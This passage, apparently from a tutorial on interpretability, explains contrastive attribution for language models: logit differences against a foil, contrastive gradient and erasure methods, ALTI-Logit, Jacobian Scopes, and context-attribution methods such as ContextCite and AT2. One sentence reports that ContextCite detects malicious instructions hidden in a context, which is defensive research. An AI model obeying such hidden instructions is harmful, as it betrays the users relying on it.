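*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives another reason to use a foil. A vocabulary often contains several tokens with the same meaning, and these compete for probability. Suppose "big", "large" and "small" are the only candidates and all have a logit of 2, and then a word in the prefix raises both "big" and "large" to 4. The log-odds of "large" against all other tokens rise by only 0.57, because the logit of "big" rises too, while the logit difference between "large" and "small" rises by 2.

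### The log-odds between two tokens

The logit difference equals the log-odds between two tokens because the softmax total $Z$ cancels, as it did in the odds against all other tokens:

$$\log\frac{p_t}{p_f}=\log\frac{e^{u_t}/Z}{e^{u_f}/Z}=u_t-u_f$$

If the target and the foil were the only two tokens, the target's log-odds would equal the difference between their logits. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, prove the same result for image classifiers with two categories. In the Paris example, the logit difference of 3 between "Paris" and "Lyon" gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 in a choice between those two.

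A single raw logit has no such meaning. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that GPT-2's raw logit for the target is typically around −100, so a method whose contributions must add up to that logit explains an arbitrary offset. The paper instead subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary, or uses a logit difference when there is a natural foil.

### Three methods made contrastive

Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods. In the formulas below, $q_t$ and $q_f$ are the model's outputs for the target and the foil, such as their logits, and $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$.

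**Contrastive gradient norm** adds up the absolute values of the gradient of the difference:

$$S_i=\lVert\nabla_{x_i}(q_t-q_f)\rVert_1$$

It measures how sensitive the choice is to a token, but not which of the two outputs the token favours.

**Contrastive gradient × input** multiplies the same gradient by the token's embedding, number by number, and adds up the products:

$$S_i=\nabla_{x_i}(q_t-q_f)\cdot x_i$$

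The result is positive if the token favours the target and negative if it favours the foil. The result is a quick estimate of how much the difference would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero.

**Contrastive erasure** actually sets the embedding to zero and runs the model again:

$$S_i=\bigl[q_t(x)-q_t(x_{\neg i})\bigr]-\bigl[q_f(x)-q_f(x_{\neg i})\bigr]$$

This is leave-one-out with the logit difference as the score.

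For gradient × input and erasure, the contrastive attribution is the target's attribution minus the foil's. For the gradient norm, the analyst has to subtract the two gradients before taking absolute values, because that step removes the signs.

### A test on English grammar

To check whether the contrastive versions find better evidence, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which a small change makes one sentence ungrammatical. For example, "Many teenagers were helping themselves" becomes ungrammatical if "herself" replaces "themselves", and the evidence for "themselves" is the word "teenagers". They tested five grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement, which BLiMP divides into narrower patterns called paradigms. Yin and Neubig report 12 paradigms, although their tables list 11. They used two models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo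 with 2.7 billion.

For each sentence, a rule identified the word that determined the correct form, and the researchers checked how highly each method ranked that word. One of their measures, mean reciprocal rank, scores each sentence 1 if the word ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages the scores. The table shows three of the results for GPT-2.

| Paradigm | Average distance to the evidence, in tokens | Random ranking | Gradient × input, ordinary | Gradient × input, contrastive | Erasure, ordinary | Erasure, contrastive |
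|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a pronoun ("herself" or "himself") | 2.94 | 0.718 | 0.468 | 0.791 | 0.764 | 0.964 |
| Verb after a distracting noun ("a sketch of lights doesn't") | 3.94 | 0.494 | 0.369 | 0.631 | 0.434 | 0.502 |
| Noun after "this" or "these" | 1.00 | 0.449 | 0.983 | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.363 |

On average, the contrastive versions ranked the evidence higher, and Yin and Neubig found that this advantage mostly grew as the evidence got farther from the target. The individual comparisons are more mixed. Three methods and 11 paradigms give 33 comparisons per model. On GPT-2, the contrastive version had the better reciprocal rank in 23 of them, and all ten exceptions come from the four paradigms where the evidence is usually the word just before the target. On GPT-Neo, the contrastive version did better in only 18, and contrastive gradient × input did better in only three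 of its 11.

The exceptions partly reflect the design of the test. A method that always favours the last token will score well whenever the last token is the evidence, even if it would give the same answer for any target. But that doesn't explain why contrastive erasure did worse than a random ranking in the last row of the table, where the word before the noun determines whether the noun is singular or plural.

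The test also assumes that the model relies on the word a grammarian would point to. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) therefore class it as a test of plausibility (whether an explanation looks right to people) rather than faithfulness (whether it matches what the model's output depends on). To test faithfulness, they had a second model rewrite the tokens an attribution ranked highest, in steps of 10% of the text, until the first model changed its answer or half the text had been rewritten. A more faithful attribution should require less rewriting to change the answer.

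For a version of Google's Gemma 2B fine-tuned to classify film reviews, contrastive gradient norm needed 33.5% of the text on average, erasure 35.5% and gradient × input 40.5%, compared with 44.6% for a random ranking. Contrastive KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, at 44.1% and 45.7%, were no better than random. Their failure is weak evidence against contrast itself, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh rescaled these two methods' attributions for the target and the foil separately before subtracting them, so the results no longer sum to the logit difference. They also approximated the integral with only five steps. Because they tested only contrastive versions, their results don't show whether adding a foil makes an attribution more faithful.

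### A test with users

Yin and Neubig also tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. They showed ten graduate students in machine learning a prefix and two possible next tokens, and asked which token GPT-2 had given the higher probability. Most questions came with an explanation from one of four methods. The study used 20 pairs of easily confused words, such as "herself" and "himself", and collected 4,000 answers.

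| Explanation shown | Correct answers | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 64.9% |

After adjusting for differences between students and word pairs, the researchers estimated that contrast raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, at the usual threshold of statistical significance (*p* = 0.050). Students' usefulness ratings rose by 6.3 points, a much more reliable difference, though nearly all of it came from erasure. In the half of the cases where GPT-2 had given the wrong word the higher probability, students did about as well as chance, whichever explanation they saw. The task also suited contrastive explanations, since students chose between the same two tokens that those explanations compared.

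### Splitting the difference among the parts of a network

Nearly all language models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a running total called the residual stream, a long list of numbers that starts as the token's embedding. Each layer adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the output of a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each position separately. The final total $h$ is therefore the sum of the outputs $o_c$ of all components $c$, counting the embedding as a component.

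To get a token's logit, the network multiplies $h$ by a fixed list of numbers for that token, $U_t$ for the target and $U_f$ for the foil, and adds up the products. The logit difference then splits in the same way as $h$:

$$u_t-u_f=h\cdot(U_t-U_f)=\sum_c o_c\cdot(U_t-U_f)$$

Each term is the number of logits by which one component favours the target over the foil. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), a paper on text classifiers, points out that only two of the many directions in which $h$ can vary matter for a given contrast, those of the target and the foil. The logit difference varies with $h$ only along the difference between these two directions. The log-odds against all other tokens don't split into one term per component, because the log-sum-exp of the competing logits isn't a sum of separate contributions from the components.

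The formula leaves out the normalisation that transformers apply to $h$ before the final multiplication. They divide $h$ by a measure of its overall size, $\sigma$, which depends on all the components together. Analysts keep the split additive by computing $\sigma$ once for the real text and treating it as a constant. The resulting shares add up to the actual difference, but they don't predict what the difference would be without a component, because removing one can change $\sigma$. Suppose three components contribute 4, 2 and −1 before the division, and $\sigma$ is 2. Their shares are 2, 1 and −0.5, which add up to 2.5. If the first component were removed, $\sigma$ might fall to 1.25, and the difference would be 1/1.25 = 0.8 instead of the 0.5 obtained by adding the other two shares.

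In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) used this split to find parts of GPT-2 that help with grammar. One dimension of a late MLP consistently raised the logits of singular nouns relative to plural ones after "this" or "that", such as "movie" over "movies" after "William described this". In sentences such as "Yvette decided to give a banana to", some attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) raised the correct name relative to the wrong one, while others lowered it. Researchers also often use the logit difference as a score in activation patching, where they copy internal states from one run of a model into another.

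### ALTI-Logit

A split among components doesn't yet show which tokens of the prefix mattered, because by the middle layers each position's state mixes information from several tokens. Ferrando and colleagues' method, ALTI-Logit, traces the contributions back in five steps:

1. Split the output of each attention block at the last position into one part for every position it drew on, holding the attention weights and the normalisation fixed.
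2. Multiply each part by the target's list $U_t$, which gives the logits that the position contributed at that layer.
3. Estimate what proportion of each position's state came from each original token, using an earlier method called ALTI.
4. Divide each position's logits among the original tokens in these proportions, and add up the results over all layers.
5. Do the same for the foil and subtract.

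In the paper's illustration, one position contributes 10 logits to the word "time" and another contributes 4. The token "upon" makes up half of the first position's state and a quarter of the second's, so it receives credit for 5 + 1 = 6 of those logits.

ALTI-Logit does best when the evidence is far from the predicted token. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1. ALTI-Logit traces this to the singular subject "report", whereas the three contrastive methods from Yin and Neubig's paper don't identify it and disagree with one another. Ferrando and colleagues also repeated most of the BLiMP test on GPT-2 XL. On verbs after a distracting noun, ALTI-Logit had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.945, compared with 0.686 for the best of the three older methods. On another dataset, where the subject came an average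 of 16 tokens before the verb, the figures were 0.625 and 0.489. But contrastive gradient norm did better on two of the nine BLiMP paradigms, one of which tests whether a sentence needs a living subject (0.721 against 0.514).

These tests still compare attributions with grammar, and the tracing depends on ALTI's assumption that each state is a weighted average of the states below it. The tokens' shares also cover only what the attention blocks add to the last position, not what the MLPs add there, so they need not sum to the full logit difference. Ferrando and colleagues recommend using the method alongside others for debugging, not as a definitive explanation.

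### How the pairwise contrasts combine

The log-odds against all other tokens are a combination of the logit differences with each of them. To see this, start with the odds against the target:

$$\frac{1-p_t}{p_t}=\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{e^{u_j}}{e^{u_t}}=\sum_{j\neq t}e^{-(u_t-u_j)}$$

Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=-\log\sum_{j\neq t}e^{-(u_t-u_j)}$$

In the four-token example, the logit of "Paris" exceeds those of "Lyon", "the" and "a" by 3, 3 and 4. The exponentials of the negatives of these differences are 0.0498, 0.0498 and 0.0183, which sum to 0.1179. The log-odds of "Paris" against the other three tokens combined is therefore −log 0.1179 = 2.14.

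Close competitors matter most individually. A competitor 3 logits behind the target adds 0.05 to the odds against it, while one 10 logits behind adds less than 0.0001. But a large vocabulary can contain many weak competitors, and their contributions add up. If the target leads each of 1,000 competitors by 5 logits, it is about 148 times as likely as any one of them, but its log-odds are 5 − 6.91 = −1.91, which is a probability of only 13%.

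Differentiating the formula shows how attributions combine:

$$\nabla\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{p_j}{1-p_t}\,\nabla(u_t-u_j)$$

The gradient of the log-odds is a weighted average of the gradients of the pairwise contrasts. Each competitor's weight is its share of the probability not given to the target (0.42 for "Lyon", 0.42 for "the" and 0.16 for "a"). An explanation against all other tokens is therefore already contrastive, but it averages over the foils.

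Larger changes, such as removing a word, also shift the weights. Removing "France" in the original version of the example changes the four logits from 5, 2, 2 and 1 to 3, 1, 2 and 2. The lead of "Paris" falls by 1 over "Lyon", by 2 over "the" and by 3 over "a". The weighted average of these falls is 1.73 using the weights from before the removal and 2.27 using the weights from after it. The true fall in log-odds is 2.00, which lies between the two averages.

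Image classification offers some evidence that this weighting is useful. A method from 2022 explains a category by subtracting the same weighted average of its competitors. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated its experiments on nine networks in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. When they adjusted pixels to follow the weighted contrast, or the contrast with the strongest competitor alone, both the correct category's probability and the networks' accuracy rose. Following the raw logit, or the contrast with a plain average of all competitors, mainly raised the logit.

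Piland and colleagues nevertheless recommend the plain average when there are many categories, because it varies less from case to case. They report that it gives the same heatmaps as the raw logit on ordinary networks, but is more reliable when someone has trained a network to produce misleading heatmaps without changing its decisions. Matching the raw logit is hardly an advantage for explaining a word choice. At any given step, nearly all the words in a language model's vocabulary have little chance of being chosen, so a plain average mostly compares the target with irrelevant words.

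### Choosing the foil

The score for "France" depends on the foil. It is 1 when the foil is "Lyon", 2 when it is "the" and 3 when it is "a". The word explains more about why the model named a city at all than about which French city it named. Each score is correct for its foil, but a reader who sees only one could easily misjudge how much the model relied on "France".

Yin and Neubig found that such differences follow a pattern. They took ten common words from each major part of speech as targets, compared each with 10,000 foils across 500 sentences, and grouped the foils that produced similar explanations. For the target "he", one group consisted of feminine pronouns such as "she", "her" and "herself". For "page", one group consisted of plural nouns, including "tabs", "icons" and "doors". An analyst asking why a model chose a singular noun may therefore get much the same answer from many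 different plural foils.

If the analyst has no particular alternative in mind, a simple rule is to use the highest-scoring competitor. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) follows this rule when the target is the correct answer. It fixes the target and the foil before altering anything, so the foil can't change partway through. In the Paris example, the lead over "Lyon" falls by 1 when "France" is removed. If the analyst used the strongest competitor in each run, the lead would fall by 2, because "the" and "a" have overtaken "Lyon".

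In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that a foil can be hard to find outside textbook examples. They studied mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on four benchmarks covering instruction-following, agent tasks, maths and coding. The target was the first wrong token, and the foil had to be a token that would have corrected the answer. No foil met this requirement in 37% to 68% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. After all the checks, only 17% to 41% of the failures remained.

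When a foil did exist, the attribution was often informative. In one case, the user had forbidden commas and the model wrote one anyway. With "and" as the foil, the instruction about commas should have counted against the comma. It did in a 4-billion-parameter model, but not in the 0.6-billion-parameter model that made the mistake. Attribution to the prefix revealed a likely cause in most cases from three of the benchmarks, but many maths errors remained unexplained. In one of these, the model had to continue "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4" and wrote "0" instead of "1". The correct digit depends on a calculation inside the network, and no word in the prefix reveals it.

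Deciding whether an attribution explained a mistake was also partly subjective. Two annotators at first agreed on only 47% to 71% of the cases, although they reached 88% on the coding benchmark after discussing their criteria. To see how much the foil mattered, Tan and colleagues tried three other foils in each of 12 cases. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the target stayed the same. This suggests that the choice of foil matters little among plausible corrections of the same error, but 12 cases are few, and attributions will probably differ more between foils that test different distinctions, as "crying" and "walking" do.

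### When the foil moves and the target doesn't

A logit difference can also hide which token's logit changed. Suppose removing one word lowers the logit of "Paris" by 2, while removing another raises the logit of "Lyon" by 2 and does not change that of "Paris". Both words receive an attribution of 2, but only the first supported "Paris"; the second lowered the logit of "Lyon". A word that strongly supports both tokens receives almost no attribution, as "from" does in the example of the barking dog.

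Contrastive erasure and gradient × input subtract one attribution from another, so an analyst can report the two parts separately. Subtracting the vocabulary's average logit first, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* does, removes any shift common to all tokens. Reporting both tokens' probabilities as well shows whether either token was likely. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small favoured "has" over "have" by about 22 to 1, but the probability of "has" was only 2.2%.

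## Explaining the whole distribution or the whole response

An attribution can also explain the whole next-token distribution, which suits cases where several next words would have been equally good. Or it can explain a complete response, since people usually want to know why a model gave an answer, not why the answer began with a particular word. But a score for the whole distribution doesn't show which next token a word in the prefix made more likely, and a score for a whole response doesn't show which part of the response depended on which part of the prompt.

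### Changes that the target's log-odds miss

Changes in the logits of the target's competitors can cancel out in the target's log-odds. In the Paris example, when "Paris" has a logit of 3, its log-odds are 0.14 whether "Lyon" has a logit of 2 and "a" a logit of 1, or the reverse. An attribution of log-odds therefore gives no credit to an input word whose only effect is to swap those two logits.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution $q$ is from another distribution $p$:

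$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The KL divergence between two next-token distributions is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. For the swap of "Lyon" and "a" it is 0.12. An analyst could remove each token in turn and record the KL divergence, which is leave-one-out without a target token. The result can't be negative, so it shows how much the removed token mattered but not which next tokens it made more likely.

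### Jacobian Scopes

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, estimate such effects from gradients. Let $h$ be the network's final state at the last position, after normalisation, and $x_i$ the embedding of token $i$. The Jacobian $J_i=\partial h/\partial x_i$ is a table that states how each number in $h$ responds to each number in $x_i$. The analyst picks a direction $v$ in which $h$ can move and computes

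$$S_i=\lVert v^{\top}J_i\rVert_2$$

A token's score is the most that a small change in its embedding could move $h$ along $v$, per unit of change. A single backward pass gives the scores for all tokens. The choice of $v$ determines what the scores explain.

**Semantic Scope** uses $U_t$, the list of numbers that turns $h$ into the target's logit, so it is a gradient norm of the raw logit. In one example, a LLaMA-3.2 model's prediction of "liberal" depended most on "Columbia", and its prediction of "conservative" on "the South".

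**Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small change of $h$ alters the whole distribution most. An ordinary gradient of the KL divergence is no help here, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient is zero. The curvature around that minimum does carry information. For a small change $\delta$ in $h$, the divergence is about $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}F\delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix:

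$$F=\sum_j p_j\,(U_j-\bar U)(U_j-\bar U)^{\top}$$

Here $\bar U$ is the probability-weighted average of the tokens' lists. $F$ describes how the likely tokens' lists spread around that average, and Fisher Scope follows the direction of greatest spread. If only two tokens have non-negligible probability, this direction is $U_t-U_f$, and the method reduces to the gradient norm of their logit difference. With more candidates, it finds the main contrast among them, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a foil.

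**Temperature Scope** uses the direction of $h$. Lengthening $h$ multiplies every logit by the same factor, as lowering the temperature does. The scores therefore show which input tokens affect how concentrated the next-token distribution is.

A translation from Dante's *Inferno* shows when it is better to explain the whole distribution than a single token. For the Italian "mondo", the model gave "world" a high probability, and Fisher Scope traced the prediction to "mondo" alone. But for a line that means roughly "I pray thee to bring me to another's mind", the model spread its probability over several openings, each suggesting a different phrasing. An attribution for any one opening would have explained an arbitrary choice. Fisher Scope instead traced the whole distribution to several words of the Italian phrase.

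Liu and colleagues recommend Temperature Scope for number sequences. When LLaMA-3.2 continued a chaotic but repetitive series, the influential tokens were in earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. When it continued a random walk, which has no recurring patterns, recent numbers mattered more.

### Results on LAMBADA and IWSLT2017

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word readers can guess only from the wider context, and IWSLT2017, a set of German passages with English translations. They replaced the embeddings of the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The table shows the average fall for four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. A larger fall means the method found tokens that were more important to the prediction.

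| Model and dataset | Random | Better of two older methods | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | 0.26 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, translation | 0.25 | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.20 |

The best Scope did significantly better than the better of the two older methods, gradient × input and integrated gradients, in ten of the twelve combinations. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better on translation with Gemma-3 4B. Most of the gains are small, and the largest is 0.16. Fisher Scope alone had a better average than both older methods in eleven combinations, so the gains don't depend on picking the best Scope after seeing the results.

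Fisher and Temperature Scope did surprisingly well in a test of the target's log-probability, even though they don't use the target token. Liu and colleagues suggest that the context tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones that the model's likely predictions depend on most. The two-token case makes this plausible, because if the correct word is a leading candidate, the direction that separates the candidates also separates that word from its rivals. The same reasoning suggests that Fisher Scope would give little weight to a token as unlikely as "vodka" in SHAP's example, since $F$ weights each token by its probability.

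All three scores are lengths, so they have no sign and don't add up to a total. They also rely on the network's response to very small changes, which may differ from its response to the removal of a word. And they can exaggerate the importance of the earliest tokens in the text, because attention heads often attend to those tokens regardless of what they are.

### Adding up the tokens of a response

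A response has many tokens, and its probability is the product of their probabilities, each given everything before it. For a prompt $x$ and a response $r_1,\dots,r_\ell$, the chain rule of probability gives

$$\log P(r\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\log P(r_k\mid x,r_1,\dots,r_{k-1})$$

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Attributions computed with leave-one-out, Shapley values or integrated gradients add in the same way, so a prompt word's effect on the response's log-probability is the sum of its effects on the tokens' log-probabilities.

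To get the log-odds of a response, an analyst has to multiply the token probabilities and convert the product, because log-odds don't add across tokens. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 have log-odds of 2.20 each. These sum to 4.39, which would imply a probability of 0.988 for the pair, higher than for either token alone. The pair's actual probability is 0.81, so its log-odds are 1.45. As with single tokens, the log-odds differ much from the log-probability only if the probability is fairly high. With 20 tokens at 0.999 each, the log-probability is −0.02 and the log-odds are 3.90. With 20 tokens at 0.9, the log-probability is −2.11 and the log-odds are −1.98, and with 100 such tokens both are −10.54. For long responses, the choice between log-odds and log-probability hardly affects the score of the original text.

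### ContextCite

The usual recipe for linear surrogate models comes from ContextCite, a method for tracing a response to a supplied context, such as a set of news articles. In full, its steps are:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences. The user's question is not a source, so it always stays in place.
2. Choose the whole response or any continuous passage of it. If the passage comes later in the response, the text before it stays in the prefix.
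3. Draw random selections of sources, giving each source an even chance of staying, and delete the others.
4. For each selection, use teacher forcing to get the probabilities of the passage's tokens, multiply them, and convert the product to log-odds.
5. Fit a linear formula by Lasso regression and read its weights as the sources' attributions.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite needed 32 runs to find the two sentences that mattered most. The log-odds formed four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences were present. Removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of the changes from removing each alone, so a linear formula fitted well. The effects would not add up this way if the two sentences stated the same fact.

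The attributions identify the sentences that caused the model to generate a passage, whether or not they support it. If the model misreads a sentence and generates a false claim as a result, that sentence should get a high score. If the model relied on what it learned in training, no source should get a high score.

*ContextCite* tested the method on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini with two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset. It measured how far the response's log-probability fell after deleting the one, three or five top-ranked sources, and how well the sources' scores predicted the effects of random deletions. With only 32 runs, the method matched or beat leave-one-out, gradient norms, average attention weights and semantic similarity. Average attention came close to the method on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. In a separate test with malicious instructions hidden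 in the context, the method ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time.

### Cheaper estimates

Thirty-two extra runs for every passage is expensive when contexts are long, and later methods mostly try to reduce this cost.

AttriBoT returns to leave-one-out, with the response's log-probability as the score, and combines several shortcuts that together can make it more than 300 times faster. It reuses the model's stored calculations for the text before the deleted source, which saves about half the work. It scores whole paragraphs first and then only the sentences in the highest-scoring paragraphs. It can also use a smaller model from the same family to compute the scores or to discard unimportant sources. On a question-answering dataset, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores, which justifies starting with paragraphs. Because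 the shortcuts approximate leave-one-out, they can still miss a fact that appears twice in the context.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* introduces AT2, a method that learns from deletions once and then reuses the result. AT2 scores a source by a weighted sum of the attention it receives from each of the model's heads. Finding the weights takes about 64,000 model runs, with 32 random deletions for each of 2,000 training examples. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half as long as one run of the model. In tests, AT2 did about as well as fitting a new formula for each response, even on models where a plain average of attention failed. AT2 chooses its weights for correlation with the response's log-odds, which ignores scale, so a score of 2 doesn't mean that deleting the source would lower the log-odds by 2. AT2 can also trace a final answer to reasoning the model wrote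 before it.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, ask how many runs leave-one-out really needs. They give each source a weight that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed) and scale the attention to the source accordingly. The response's log-probability then changes smoothly with the weights, so a Taylor expansion around the full prompt can approximate it. Their algorithm estimates the terms of this expansion from random combinations of weights. If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition they call stability, the number of evaluations needed for an error of about $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to

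$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

The number of evaluations need not grow with the number of sources. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor. Each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run because it includes higher-order derivatives. The only test used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a prompt with 12 passages, one of which contained the answer. They computed that passage's effect exactly and estimated the effects of the other 11. They acknowledge that direct leave-one-out may be faster for so few passages.

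### Averaging over every possible replacement

Most of these methods delete or mask text. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, instead treat one token of the prompt as unknown and average over everything it could have been:

$$A_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid x)}{\sum_{x_i'}P(x_i'\mid x_{\setminus i})\,P(r\mid x')}$$

Here $x'$ is the prompt with $x_i'$ in place of $x_i$, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The weights $P(x_i'\mid x_{\setminus i})$ follow from the model's own predictions by Bayes' rule. Each weight is proportional to the probability of the replacement given the text before it, times the probability of the rest of the prompt given that text and the replacement. The result is the prediction of a consistent predictor that isn't given the token. The weight-of-evidence formula requires this prediction, and deleting the token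 doesn't provide it.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the response is "Paris", with a probability of 0.9. If "France" is unknown, the model gives it a weight of 0.1, and "Paris" has an average probability of 0.001 with the other candidates in its place. The average probability of "Paris" over all candidates is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0909, so "France" scores log(0.9/0.0909) = 2.29.

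The sum always includes the original token, so the score cannot exceed −log $P(x_i\mid x_{\setminus i})$, or 2.30 in this example. If the rest of the prompt makes a token obvious, its score can therefore be at most slightly above zero, even if the response depends on the information the token repeats. This fits the experiments, in which most tokens with scores near zero were easy for the model to guess from their surroundings.

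A negative score means that the response would have been more likely, on average, with other tokens in that place. In one prompt, the word "Passage" introduced a text about the Cassini probe, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a muddled answer to a question about the probe's launch date. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, and the model favored a token that would have completed "Sentence". After Shilpika and colleagues changed the word to "Sentence", the model answered "The answer is 1997."

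They tested the score on eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and compared it with five other methods on six of those models. The score was usually better than the others or close to them, but the comparison used only seven prompts, which is too few for a reliable ranking. The method is very slow because it has to try every token in the vocabulary at each position of the prompt. They plan to try restricting the sum to the most probable replacements, which would make it faster.

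### One answer, several wordings

The response scores so far measure the probability of an exact sequence of tokens, but a model can express the same answer in many ways. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France starts its answer with "Paris" 40% of the time and with "The" 60% of the time, and 95% of the answers that start with "The" also name Paris. The probability that the model names Paris is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.97.

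The user now adds "answer in one word", which raises the probability of "Paris" as the first token to 0.95. Its log-odds rise from −0.41 to 2.94, a gain of 3.35, larger than the effect of "France" in the first leave-one-out example. But if 40% of the remaining answers also name Paris, the probability of that answer is still 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.97, so the instruction changed only the wording of the answer.

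Log-odds also magnify small changes in the probability of a nearly certain answer. If 95% of the remaining answers named Paris, its probability would rise by less than three percentage points, but its log-odds would rise by 2.51.

An analyst could also make the opposite mistake by explaining the first token, "The", when the model wrote "The capital is Paris". The model might begin with "The" just as often when asked about Italy, so the attribution would give "France" almost no credit, even though that word determines the answer.

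*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem, in which different ways of saying the same thing compete for a fixed total of probability. Here whole sentences compete, as the tokens "big" and "large" did in the earlier discussion of foils.

Scoring the complete response has the same problem. With the one-word instruction, the probability that the answer starts with "The" falls from 0.6 to at most 0.05. The log-probability of "The capital is Paris" therefore falls by at least 2.48 if its later tokens keep their probabilities. The instruction would count heavily against the response even though it didn't affect the meaning. ContextCite avoids this case because the instruction is part of the question, not the context, but a sentence in the context can also influence style. A more direct solution is to sample many answers to each version of the prompt and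 count how many name Paris, although this takes many runs and the counts vary by chance.

### Models that return only text

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a framework for explaining summaries and answers that a model bases on a supplied document. If the model returns probabilities for its whole vocabulary, MExGen can use the average log-probability of the original response's tokens. If it returns only text, the model writes a new response after each alteration of the document, and a function called a scalarizer compares the new response with the original response and produces a number.

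The scalarizers include measures of similarity in meaning. Another scalarizer, much like SHAP's similarity model, uses a second language model's probability for the original response. Another takes the log-odds that the new response follows from the original, as estimated by a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another.

In an illustration of the method, a model answers a question about where Beyoncé was born with "She was born and raised in Houston". Without the words "and raised" in the document, it answers "She was born in Houston". This scores only 0.4 out of 1, although the birthplace is the same. A test of whether the new answer follows from the original should handle this case better, since being born and raised in Houston implies being born there. But a much vaguer answer, such as "She was born in a city", would also pass.

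To limit the number of runs, MExGen starts with large units such as paragraphs or sentences and splits only the most important ones into phrases and words. One of its algorithms, C-LIME, fits a linear formula like LIME's but uses perhaps five or ten runs per unit and removes only a few units at a time. In tests on summaries and question answering, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that MExGen's explanations were more faithful than those from the alternatives, which included prompting a model to explain its own output. Some text-only scalarizers gave explanations close to those based on log-probabilities. Users rated some methods as more faithful than others even though the automatic tests had found them similar.

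### Which words came from which source

The main objection to scoring a whole response is that the score doesn't show which words depended on which source. Suppose a model uses one source sentence about the census and another about sport to write that Paris has 2.1 million residents and hosted the Olympics in 2024. The table shows how much the log-probability might fall if we removed each source sentence.

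| Removed sentence | Fall for "2.1 million" | Fall for "2024" | Fall for other words | Fall for whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Sport | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 3.2 |

The totals are the same, so a reader can't use them to decide which sentence to check for the population figure. Effects can also cancel in a total, as when a sentence makes one word of the response more likely and another less likely.

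With leave-one-out and log-probability, an analyst can produce the full table without extra runs, because each teacher-forced run already returns the probability of every token in the response. The same runs could produce a table of log-odds, but only the log-probability columns add up to the total.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, make the case for this finer detail with a model that recommends a drug. One part of its response concerns how often migraines occur and another concerns the risk of liver damage, so a single supporting sentence may cover the benefit and omit the danger. Their method attributes each token of the response separately:

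1. For every token in the context, store a numerical summary of the text before it.
2. Summarise the text before the response token in the same way, and find the context tokens whose preceding text is most similar.
3. Let these neighbours vote on the next token, with closer matches counting for more.
4. Compute each neighbour's Shapley value for whether the vote selects the token that the model actually wrote.

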